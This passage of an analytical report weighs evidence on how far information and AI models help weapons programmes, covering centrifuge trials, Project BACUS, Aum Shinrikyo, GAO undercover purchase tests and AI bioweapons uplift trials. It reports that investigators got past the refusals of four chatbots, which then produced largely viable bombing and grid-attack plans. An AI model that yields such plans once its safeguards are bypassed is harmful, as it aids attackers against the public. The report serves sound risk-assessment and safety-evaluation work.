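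That is at most 19 person-years of work, about six times what the Livermore design took. The trial is the better evidence in this respect, because the Union Carbide team had to build something that worked, while the Livermore designers didn't have to build anything.

The trial is weaker evidence about who could do the work. The team belonged to an experienced nuclear contractor and started from the Soviet design that Zippe had just reproduced. Nothing in the published account indicates that its members were beginners. The trial shows that a small professional team with a good starting design could develop the machine quickly, but not that an inexperienced team could. A working cascade is also far short of a plant that produces enough uranium for a bomb.

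In their February 1960 report, Union Carbide's analysts had already estimated how long different kinds of country would need to build such a plant. They revised their estimates in 1964, after the trial.

| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, without US knowledge | 1964 estimate, with some US knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as Sweden or West Germany | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
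| Intermediate, such as Brazil or Israel | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Little industry, such as Egypt | 8 years, with help from an industrial country | Could not do it alone | 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

The last two columns come close to an estimate of uplift, because they compare the same country with and without certain information. The analysts thought that some knowledge of American developments would save an industrial country three years out of eight and an intermediate one two out of nine. They thought information alone would not be enough for a country with little industry. These are one contractor's judgements, and no experiment has tested them.

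The 1964 report listed Pakistan among the countries with little industrial or technological skill. Pakistan later built its plant with stolen plans and equipment from foreign suppliers, much as the analysts had said such a country would have to. It spent six years on the centrifuge design, which fits within the nine years they estimated for a complete plant. But the categories date from 1964, and if Kemp is right about how far ordinary industry has advanced, many countries that belonged in the lowest category then would now belong in a higher one.

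Other officials of the period underestimated rival countries. In 1959 the Commission's director of classification argued for keeping centrifuges away from China. He thought China would not have gaseous diffusion, another method of enrichment, "for many years to come", but it had already started building a plant for this, which it finished in 1963.

### Which obstacles could AI help remove?

An AI model's most obvious contribution would be information, and the record suggests that information saved some programmes years but rarely decided the outcome. In the 1964 estimates, an intermediate country would still have needed seven years even with American knowledge. A model trained on public text wouldn't contain such secret knowledge, but it might help users notice that a set of plans was incomplete or understand the reasons behind a design choice. Khan's customers lacked both kinds of help.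 Countries like Iraq, which had scientists who could act on good advice, would be best placed to benefit, whereas Libya had far fewer people who could use it.

Someone still has to make the parts and find out why the machine broke. The home-grown programmes suggest that a competent team can learn this through practice in about two years. A model that helped diagnose faults might shorten that learning, but it couldn't replace it. If the basic centrifuge is as easy to build as Kemp argues, a model would also save less time.

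Supply problems held Libya back. It couldn't make what it needed, and other governments could trace what it bought, so better answers to technical questions would not have helped it to receive its cargo. Montgomery expects AI to have little net effect on proliferation, since it could help a state to develop centrifuge components quickly but could also help others to find the plant. However, he mostly discusses software that analyses images and news reports, and hardly mentions models that answer a builder's questions, so his discussion is of limited use for assessing them.

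Poor organisation seems to be the obstacle that information can do least to remove. A chatbot can draft a project plan, but it can't make a ruler tolerate bad news or stop two laboratories from fighting over a budget. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists institutions able to manage a large construction project among the things a weapons programme needs, along with money, materials and several kinds of specialist.

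AI could also make a programme easier to manage by reducing the number of specialists it needs. If a model did the work of several specialists, the programme would have fewer people to recruit, supervise and keep quiet, and a badly run state might cope with 20 staff where it would have failed with 200. No past programme offers evidence about this. A test that gives one person a chatbot for a few hours wouldn't detect the effect either, because detecting it would require comparing whole teams over months.

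## Chemical and biological tests: Project BACUS and Aum Shinrikyo

For biological weapons, the US government went beyond a paper design. In 1999 and 2000, a Pentagon agency built a small germ factory from parts that anyone could buy and ran it twice with harmless bacteria. A few years earlier, a Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, had tried to make chemical and biological weapons, with plenty of money and some trained scientists. People on both sides of the debate over how hard such weapons are to make cite these two cases.

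### A germ factory in a recreation hall

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency called its project BACUS, for Biotechnology Activity Characterization by Unconventional Signatures. In intelligence work, a signature is anything observable that reveals an activity. According to *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001), the project aimed to show how easily someone could build such a plant and to find out whether a small one gives off signatures that would identify it.

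The agency set up the laboratory in a disused recreation hall at the Nevada Test Site, where the United States used to test nuclear weapons. The laboratory was about the size of a one-car garage. The team bought its equipment on the open market and grew two kinds of harmless soil bacteria, one of them an ingredient of a common pesticide, as stand-ins for anthrax. It did one run in November 1999 and another in August 2000.

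AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001) puts the cost of Project BACUS at $1.6 million, while *Nevada Test Site*, on the defence website GlobalSecurity, puts it at roughly $1 million. Even the higher figure is 8% of Kemp's $20 million estimate for a basic centrifuge plant. If equipment were the main barrier to making a biological weapon, the barrier would be low.

It is less clear who did the work. The WMD Center, a biodefence group led by two former US senators, says the participants had no background in biological weapons and no access to classified information from the old American programme. Livermore had set similar conditions for its physicists. But an experienced microbiologist could meet both conditions, and the agency declined to tell AlterNet how many people had worked in the plant. Its spokeswoman, Major Linda Ritchie, said the work called for some technical knowledge,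 perhaps of microbiology and of how to run such a plant. She thought someone like herself, with no technical background, would find it difficult. Her comments leave open whether the job needed a basic degree or years of practice.

There is also no public answer to whether a hidden plant of this kind gives off signatures that would reveal it. Ritchie would not say what signatures the agency had looked for or whether it had found any. The WMD Center's *Bio-Response Report Card* (2011) says the study found that such a plant would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for intelligence agencies to detect. Its source on the project is a book by three journalists, so this is a second-hand account of a classified result.

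It is also unclear from press reports of the time whether any supplier became suspicious of the team's orders. The plant stood inside a guarded government site, which the agency had chosen partly for its security. Real conspirators have landlords and neighbours who might notice a plant, and someone has to sign for their deliveries. The project was therefore a poor test of whether people would notice a small plant, though it could test whether sensors would detect one.

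### What harmless bacteria leave out

Growing a harmless relative of anthrax is a reasonable proxy for growing anthrax, but a poor one for the rest of a weapons effort.

The BACUS team did not have to obtain a strain that could hurt anyone, show that it had one, or work safely with a deadly organism. Ritchie said that none of the scientists fell ill, but common soil bacteria would probably not have made them ill even if they had been careless. The team never released its product, so the project did not show whether a beginner could spread a biological agent effectively. The WMD Center describes the product as "high-quality weaponized" bacteria, which is hard to reconcile with an official account in which nobody tried to use it as a weapon.

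The CIA studied dispersal separately in a project called Clear Vision, begun in 1997. It built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and tested how well the model spread a harmless substance. The builders were professionals copying a state's design. Together, the two projects cover more of the steps to a weapon than either does alone, but no single team of outsiders had to complete them all.

A more realistic test would have faced legal limits. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing biological weapons but allows defensive research. American officials disagreed about whether even the CIA's model, which used harmless stand-ins, was legal. Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001) disclosed both projects in the *New York Times* article *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* and reported that the Pentagon had not told the White House about its factory. James Leonard, who had led the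 American team negotiating the treaty, thought the secret research "foolish, but not illegal" and said that governments should do such experiments openly.

The secrecy also weakens BACUS as evidence. Pentagon officials told Miller and colleagues that the project had shown how easily a terrorist or rogue state could build a plant able to produce pounds of deadly germs. Like the Livermore verdict, this opinion comes from the institution that ran the test, and outsiders can't check it.

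### Aum Shinrikyo's two programmes

Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic religious group led by Shoko Asahara, had at least 10,000 members at its height and assets estimated at $300 million to $1 billion. Even the lowest estimate is more than 180 times the cost of BACUS. Between about 1990 and 1995, the cult worked on biological and chemical weapons. It intended to use them, so it had no reason to stop at a proxy task.

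The fullest account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011). Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led a team that interviewed important members of the cult, some of them on death row. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, earlier writers had mostly discussed the cult's chemical attacks or its bizarre character, and had paid far less attention to its biological work. The interviews are valuable because these members had done the work or watched it. But they were recalling events from some 15 years earlier, and those who had been convicted may have wanted to play down their own roles.

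Danzig and colleagues call Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme a failure. The cult tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax, and several times released what it had made, but these releases caused no known deaths. The anthrax it released in Tokyo in 1993 (the WMD Center says 1995) was a harmless strain. It is still uncertain whether the toxin work failed because the cult never had a dangerous organism or because it made mistakes later.

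The chemical programme got much further. The cult learned to make sarin, a nerve agent, and killed eight people with it in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. On 20 March 1995 it released sarin on the Tokyo underground. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

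The count of injured is probably too high, because many people who went to hospital were frightened rather than poisoned, but the death toll understates what the cult could do. In January 1995 a newspaper reported traces of sarin near one of the cult's sites, and the cult destroyed its stock. It then made the batch for Tokyo in a hurry because it expected a police raid. Danzig and colleagues concluded that the chemical programme was more capable than the Tokyo attack suggested.

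The cult's chemical weapons program was still only a partial success. The cult built a plant to make sarin in enormous quantities, but the plant never worked as intended, and the cult had trouble spreading both chemical and biological agents.

### Why the chemistry went better

When the study came out, Danzig explained the difference mainly by the kind of skill involved. He said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas someone with the right training in chemistry can "follow the recipe" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The same distinction between tacit and written knowledge came up in the discussion of the centrifuge. It doesn't make chemical weapons easy for everyone, because Danzig was describing someone already trained in chemistry.

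The leaders of the two programs also differed in relevant training. Masami Tsuchiya, who led the work on sarin, had a master's degree in organic chemistry, so he was working in his own field. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had been a graduate student in virology. The cult's main biological projects involved bacteria, which take different laboratory skills, so he was close to a beginner at his task despite his scientific training.

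Because Aum had only two programme leaders, its case can't show whether biological weapons are harder to develop than chemical ones or whether the cult simply had a better chemist than biologist. A second cult with an experienced bacteriologist would help to settle the question, but there hasn't been one. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, wrote that Aum was the only group to have tried to use biological agents to kill on a large scale.

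The other common explanation is the cult's organisation. Danzig and colleagues found that its strict hierarchy made the weapons programmes easy to start and fund, but distorted how the cult developed and judged them. Followers who had been beaten or drugged into obedience were unlikely to tell Asahara that his anthrax didn't work.

Aum's chemical and biological programmes answered to the same leader, drew on the same money and hid from the same police. Bad management affected both, so it can't alone explain why the chemists did better. It may explain why both programmes fell short of what the cult wanted. It may also have done more damage in biology, if biological work depends more on people noticing and admitting that something has gone wrong.

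Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that repeated failure did not dissuade Aum Shinrikyo. Such persistence only helps a group that can find its mistake. Eventual success would be likely if each attempt had its own independent chance of working, but when a group keeps releasing the same harmless strain, the tenth release is no more likely to work than the first.

The cult's chemists managed this to some extent, since they had accidents and failures before they killed anyone. A group's early failures therefore don't prove that it is harmless.

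### Easy access or practised skill?

The WMD Center considers BACUS the first hard evidence that a non-state group could produce sophisticated biological weapons. It also cites a 2001 report in which the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, said that the major impediments to developing such weapons had been "largely eliminated" over the previous decade. The center concludes that a small team with graduate training in several key disciplines, using equipment sold on the internet, could match the biological weapons that states made in the 1960s.

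Its other main example is the anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI concluded that a vaccine specialist at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick had made the powder alone. The WMD Center stresses that he had no work experience in turning germs into weapons. But he had spent years working with anthrax at a laboratory that kept dangerous strains of it. If the FBI was right, which some people still dispute, the case shows what one expert with good access could do, but it is very weak evidence of what anyone else could do.

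Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University interprets the record in nearly the opposite way. Her book *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2014) draws on interviews with people who had worked in the American and Soviet programmes. She found that developing biological weapons was slow, difficult and expensive, and rarely gave the results that governments expected, however much they spent. This is partly because microbes are alive and can change or die when conditions change, so a team can't count on getting the same result each time it follows the same instructions.

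In an earlier article, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued that what she calls intangible factors, including skill and the way a programme is organised, held back small programmes such as Aum's and South Africa's just as they had held back large ones. Secrecy makes the problem worse because it restricts the spread of knowledge within a programme. A member of a secret cell who can't get a culture to grow may not know who else is working on the problem, whereas a student would ask the person at the next bench.

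Kathleen Vogel, who studies how scientists work in practice, reached a similar view from civilian research. In 2002 American scientists announced that they had made poliovirus from scratch using published information, and many people took this as proof that anyone could now do the same. Vogel interviewed researchers in the field and found that the work relied on laboratory skills that even trained virologists had trouble learning from published descriptions.

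The weakness of Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence is that most of it comes from governments that wanted large stocks of reliable weapons. A terrorist group could settle for much less, as Bunn and Wier argued about crude nuclear devices. The Soviet Union also eventually made biological weapons, with tens of thousands of employees, so enough people and money can overcome a lack of skill.

The WMD Center objects more generally to arguing from past failures. It tells of an American infantry commander after the First World War who saw no reason for a tank to go faster than three miles an hour. Twenty years later, German tanks raced across Poland. The story is a fair warning that barriers can disappear, but it doesn't show that the need for laboratory skill has. A faster engine is enough to make a tank faster, but a better laboratory machine removes that need only if it takes over the part of the work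 that required skill.

The WMD Center and Ouagrham-Gormley disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The team that the WMD Center considers dangerous has graduate training in several fields, and Ouagrham-Gormley would agree that such people are far more dangerous than amateurs. They disagree about whether the team needs only that training and the means to buy supplies, or also years of practice with the particular organism and managers who let its members share what they learn.

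If its participants really were ordinary microbiologists, BACUS showed that such people could grow bacteria in quantity by 1999, which supports the WMD Center on that one step. It doesn't support the larger claim, because the project skipped the steps at which a biological programme seems most likely to fail. The WMD Center points out that most dangerous pathogens exist in nature, but Aum looked for a deadly strain of anthrax and ended up with a harmless one. On this evidence, Ouagrham-Gormley has the better argument about untrained or badly run groups. How a competent, well-organised team of microbiologists would do is much less certain, since neither case tested one on the whole task.

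If Danzig is right about recipes and feel, an aid that supplies only written instructions should help people with laboratory training more than people without it. It should also raise scores on written questions more than success in the laboratory. A questionnaire can't detect that gap, so testers have to watch people do laboratory work, as one group did in a trial of AI help published in 2026.

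## Undercover tests by the US Government Accountability Office

Project BACUS did not establish whether suppliers notice suspicious buyers. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has tested this directly for radioactive materials by having investigators pose as businesspeople and try to buy them. In spring 2026 it used the same method on AI chatbots. Both kinds of test can show whether a safeguard stops someone, but not necessarily how much that person gains by getting past it.

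### Attempts to buy radioactive material

Nothing the investigators tried to buy could have produced a nuclear explosion. The small sealed radioactive sources that industrial firms use, for instance in gauges that measure soil density, contain no useful amount of fissile material. Officials worry that these sources could be used in dirty bombs, which scatter radioactive material with ordinary explosive. A dirty bomb could contaminate part of a city, and the cleanup could be very expensive, but the blast would be no bigger than that of the explosive alone.

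The International Atomic Energy Agency sorts radioactive sources into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. Someone who handles a category 3 source without protection for some hours could suffer permanent injury, and a category 2 source could cause the same injury sooner. In the United States, buyers of such sources need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or, in most states, from a state agency.

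GAO described one test to a Senate subcommittee in July 2007. Its investigators invented two companies and applied for two licences. The Commission granted one within 28 days without visiting the company. Maryland's regulator said it would inspect the premises first, so the investigators withdrew the other application. They then got two suppliers to agree to sell them more than the Commission's licence allowed, enough to reach category 3. The Commission briefly suspended its licensing and told its staff to meet unfamiliar applicants or visit their premises.

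The two applications differed mainly in which regulator received them, so they come close to a controlled comparison. The result suggests that a visit is a useful check, but one application to each regulator is very little evidence.

GAO tried again with three invented companies and published the results in July 2016. Regulators turned down two of them and gave the third a licence. Sellers then agreed to supply that company with a category 2 quantity of radioactive material. GAO recommended that the Commission extend to category 3 the tracking and licence checks it already required for the two most dangerous categories. The commissioners did not approve work on a rule about category 3 licence checks until December 2021.

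In the test published in July 2022, the investigators had no valid licence. Both sellers they approached sold them category 3 material. GAO paid, then refused the deliveries so that the material went back. It urged the Commission to immediately require sellers to check category 3 licences with the regulator, without waiting for the new rule.

Across the three tests, GAO obtained licences in two of five applications and completed both purchases it attempted in 2022. These numbers are too small to show whether the checks improved, and the investigators had public money and no fear of arrest. Even without a control group, though, the tests show that the safeguards failed, because the law is supposed to keep these sources from anyone without a proper licence, and the investigators either got them or got sellers to promise them.

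### Four chatbots and two scenarios

Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI tools in ways that threaten national security and the economy. GAO published its answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), on 18 November 2026. According to the report's summary, investigators tested four of the most used platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO picked them using survey and web traffic data, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

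The investigators used two scenarios, a bomb meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm, and randomly assigned two platforms to each. The random assignment stopped them from giving a company the scenario its model was likely to handle worst, but it can't help to measure uplift, because GAO didn't randomise which people worked with AI.

All four platforms refused at first. The investigators bypassed the safeguards on each and had a plan from each in less than 12 hours. GAO did not disclose the prompts, the methods, or which platform had produced which plan. It noted that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

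The investigators posed as ordinary users. *Hetimi amerikan zbulon rrezikun*, an article on the Albanian news site Albeu, adds that they presented themselves as people who knew little about AI. But MeriTalk reports that they drew on outside sources and their own experience when they assembled the plans, so the test can't show how far someone with modest training would have got.

The tests also can't show how often an attempt would succeed. GAO ran one test on each platform, which is enough to prove that somebody could get past that platform's safeguards. Even if we treat the four tests as repeated trials, a true success rate of about 47% would still produce four successes out of four roughly 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). When Anthropic pointed out that there were too few trials for statistical significance, GAO agreed.

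Some of the companies' safeguards may have worked too late. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that one company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. An AI company can alert the police but can't take back text that the user has already copied, whereas a regulator that discovers an improper sale of radioactive material can still try to stop the delivery.

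### How experts judged the plans

GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and described them overall as "largely viable". FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, said the experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect. GAO had shown one of the experts, a bomb squad commander, the instructions for a device.

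The commander's opinion is better evidence than Dyson's praise for a student's nuclear design, because bomb technicians see real devices, whereas almost nobody outside the weapons laboratories can check whether a nuclear design would work. But the commander judged written instructions and did not watch anyone try to follow them. An experienced technician may also fill gaps in instructions without noticing, and a beginner might not be able to fill them.

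Some responses included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers, and one proposed a date that didn't match any scheduled event. In an interview for Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, Walsh said that the two bomb plans were "free of hallucinations", meaning invented facts. But the wrong date was probably in one of those plans, because FedScoop reports that only two of the four platforms gave exact dates, and Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* says that both bomb plans did. Perhaps Walsh meant only the technical instructions.

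GAO found the errors by checking the plans against outside sources and visiting sites. A real attacker could do some of this too, but would need to think of it and would risk being noticed while scouting a target.

GAO assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed. It changed some of its checks for safety reasons and did not test every instruction. GAO therefore assumed, without testing, that the plans would work when it concluded that malicious actors who carried them out could have caused "grave harm". The reviewers of the Livermore designers' work had the same problem, since they too had only a paper design to judge.

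### The companies' replies

All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests, and Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. Homeland Security News Wire lists the versions tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. The results may therefore not describe the products as they were in November, but that doesn't excuse the failures, because the public was using the tested versions that spring. Companies release models so often that almost any audit of this length will cover old ones by the time it is published.

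OpenAI offered the most specific evidence of improvement. It reran the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. According to OpenAI, three of the original responses did not comply with its policies, and the new model refused the requests that had led to them.

Nobody outside OpenAI has verified this, and replaying old requests is an easier test to pass than the one GAO ran, because an investigator can change the next request after a refusal. The replay is reasonable evidence that OpenAI has fixed those particular failures. To find out whether the new model is harder to misuse, someone would have to run a new test and adapt their requests to its refusals.

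Three bad responses out of 325 is less than 1%, but even a rate that low may not be reassuring. If each response had an independent 1% chance of breaking the rules, someone who sent 325 requests would have a 96% chance of getting at least one such response. Responses in a conversation aren't independent, so the real figure could be quite different. Still, a company could accurately report that its model behaved properly 99% of the time even if GAO got what it was after.

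Another possible explanation for the gap between OpenAI's count and GAO's result is that many of the individual answers were harmless and the danger came from how the investigators combined them. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. GAO referred the company to its description of its methods and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. Without the prompts and full responses, outsiders can't determine how much of the plan came from ChatGPT.

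SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it moderates accounts according to risk and considers paid American accounts, like those GAO used, lower-risk than free or foreign ones. This is a poor defence, since a person planning an attack in the United States can also pay for an account.

Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reports that Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. GAO's secrecy about its methods protects the public from imitators, but it could slow fixes to the safeguards if GAO also withholds the details from the companies.

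### Did the chatbots make planning easier?

Anthropic also objected that GAO had no baseline without a model, so it couldn't measure uplift. The objection is correct, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in making it. Nobody attempted the same two tasks with only a search engine and a library, so the test can't show whether AI made the plans better, faster to produce, or possible for less skilled people.

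GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work. Yet its own summary states that the platforms turned existing information into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months", although GAO timed only the work done with the platforms. The claim may well be true, since chatbots combine scattered information quickly. But if an investigator with a search engine would have needed 20 hours, the saving would be small, and GAO's test would have produced the same result.

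According to the summary, the information also "wasn't new". This is the biggest difference between the chatbot test and the tests with radioactive sources. Getting past a licence check gives someone material that is otherwise hard to get, but a chatbot whose safeguards have been bypassed may provide facts that were already public, arranged in a useful way. The chatbot test didn't measure the value of such an arrangement, and neither did the government or *The Progressive* when they argued about it in 1979.

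People have long made ordinary bombs without AI, so a model can't multiply the success rate as much as it could for nuclear weapons. But far more people could attempt an ordinary bombing, so even a modest rise in the rate could add more attacks than AI help with nuclear weapons would.

### What Congress may do

When GAO found faults in the licensing of radioactive materials, it could make recommendations to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It made none after the chatbot test because it had examined private companies' products rather than a government programme.

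Hassan will chair the Senate committee on homeland security in the new Congress. One of her first hearings, in January 2027, will be about AI risks, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026). In an interview for NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026), published on 24 November, she called for companies to report dangerous attempts at manipulation to the police. She also wants to bar them from releasing new models until they show that safeguards will stop people from using the models to plan violence, though no rule had followed by that date.

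The second proposal would be hard to enforce because testers can show that a safeguard fails by getting past it once, but no number of failed attempts proves that it always works. If 300 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, and that figure would apply only to the methods the testers had tried. A law could instead set a maximum failure rate and specify who must do the testing, with what skill and for how long.

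## Trials of AI help with biological weapons tasks

Researchers who study biological weapons have given some people an AI model and others only the internet, a comparison that GAO's chatbot test lacked. Their results seem to conflict. In February 2026, one team reported that AI made novices about four times as accurate on biology tasks done at a computer, while another reported that AI did not significantly help novices complete a sequence of laboratory tasks.

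### The 2024 planning trials

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), published by the think tank RAND, was an early comparison of attack plans written with and without AI. Twelve teams of three people played attackers, each planning a biological attack in one of four scenarios. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had an AI model. Experts scored the plans for viability, and those written with AI did not score significantly better. With only four unaided plans for comparison, the study could not have distinguished a modest benefit from ordinary differences between teams.

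OpenAI tested individuals instead, in a trial reported in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2024). It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use its model GPT-4 as well. The biologists assigned GPT-4 got a research version that answered questions the public version would refuse. All participants wrote answers to tasks covering five stages of an attack, from the first idea to the release, and graders marked the answers on a 10-point scale.

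With GPT-4, the biologists' average accuracy score was 0.88 points higher and the students' was 0.25 points higher. Their average completeness scores were 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant. OpenAI tested many outcomes at once, so it used a stricter threshold for significance, which reduces false alarms but makes a real effect easier to miss.

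The biologists gained more than the students on both measures. This could be chance, but it also fits the idea that users need to know a field to ask good questions and recognise wrong answers.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so neither trial says much about the models people use now. Both also stopped at written answers.

### Anthropic's trials and the safeguards on Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%, which is 38 percentage points above the internet-only group. The published uplift ratios of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4 come from these scores.

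A plan can earn most of its marks on the easy parts and still fail at the hardest step, so a mark of 63% doesn't mean a 63% chance of getting a weapon. The groups were also small. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants.

In its *System card* (2025) for the two models, Anthropic considered this trial together with expert red-teaming and several automated tests. It could not rule out that Opus 4 crossed its threshold for helping people with basic scientific training make such weapons, so it released the model under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*, these included stronger cybersecurity, measures against attempts to bypass the model's refusals, and extra systems to detect and refuse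 certain harmful requests.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company did not claim to know that the model was dangerous, but "we can't rule it out". Under this rule, the company has to show that a model is safe, so a small trial with an alarming but uncertain result is enough to trigger safeguards. That suits a risk where a wrong guess could be catastrophic. But the policy was voluntary, and Anthropic judged its own compliance.

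Anthropic has since run harder versions of these trials. Its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview lists two, one of which asked people to write a virology protocol. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a second-hand summary, reports an average of 11.6 critical failures in the internet-only group, 6.5 with the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, and 4.3 with Mythos Preview.

This looks like a large improvement, but it is hard to convert into a chance of success. If a single critical failure is enough to ruin the work, the typical protocol written with Mythos Preview would still fail, because it contains several. Suppose, for illustration, that failures occur independently. The chance that a protocol has none is then *e*⁻¹¹·⁶, or about 1 in 109,000, without AI, and *e*⁻⁴·³, or about 1 in 74, with Mythos Preview. The second chance is nearly 1,500 times the first, but only 1.4 percentage points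 higher. Real failures probably cluster in the worst protocols, which would make the true ratio much smaller.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Someone with a good protocol still has to carry it out, and if Danzig was right about recipes and feel, AI should help less with that than with writing the protocol. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices carry out laboratory work.

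The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so many already knew some biology from lectures. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, both groups could use a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions.

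Five tasks represented the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure genetic material. The researchers called the middle three tasks the core sequence, and decided before the trial began that its main outcome would be whether participants completed all three. They told participants what to achieve but not how, and had them choose supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked but couldn't ask anyone for help.

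The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the separate filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The models may therefore have helped participants more than they could have helped a member of the public. The researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines for the control group. Four of the 76 people in that group later admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

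Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups, so the staff who assessed them did not know which came from AI users. This blinding is an advantage over the Livermore experiment, in which the laboratory judged its own project. One of the trial's two funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design.

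| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who met the attendance rule | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

On the main outcome, one fewer person succeeded in the AI group than in the group without AI. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three-quarters of the time.

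AI helped most clearly with growing cells, where AI users succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates was statistically significant only among the 128 people who met the attendance rule. This one significant result is weak evidence, because leaving people out after random assignment can unbalance the groups and because the researchers tested several tasks.

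Few participants finished the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. By this estimate, there is about an 85% chance that AI helps at all. They decided on the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than a planned one.

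The same model gives a ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If the gains at each task compounded, the ratio would be about 2.9 (1.42³). It is probably lower because the people who complete all three tend to be the most able, and would often have succeeded at each task without AI.

AI users who did not finish also got further. A larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. With more time, some of them might have finished, or they might have stayed stuck at the same difficult step, in which case reaching it sooner would be of little use.

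The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. AI users requested their first materials sooner than the control group but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because videos show what a healthy cell culture or careful handling looks like.

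The control group's results matter for the older dispute about tacit knowledge because they show that people can learn at least some laboratory skills from public sources in eight weeks. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the control group managed it with only the internet. Five people completed the whole core sequence with no AI, teacher or supplied protocol.

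These novices did the tasks separately, however, and did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or carry one product through from start to finish. A terrorist group would have to do all three while hiding from the police.

### The chance of missing a doubling

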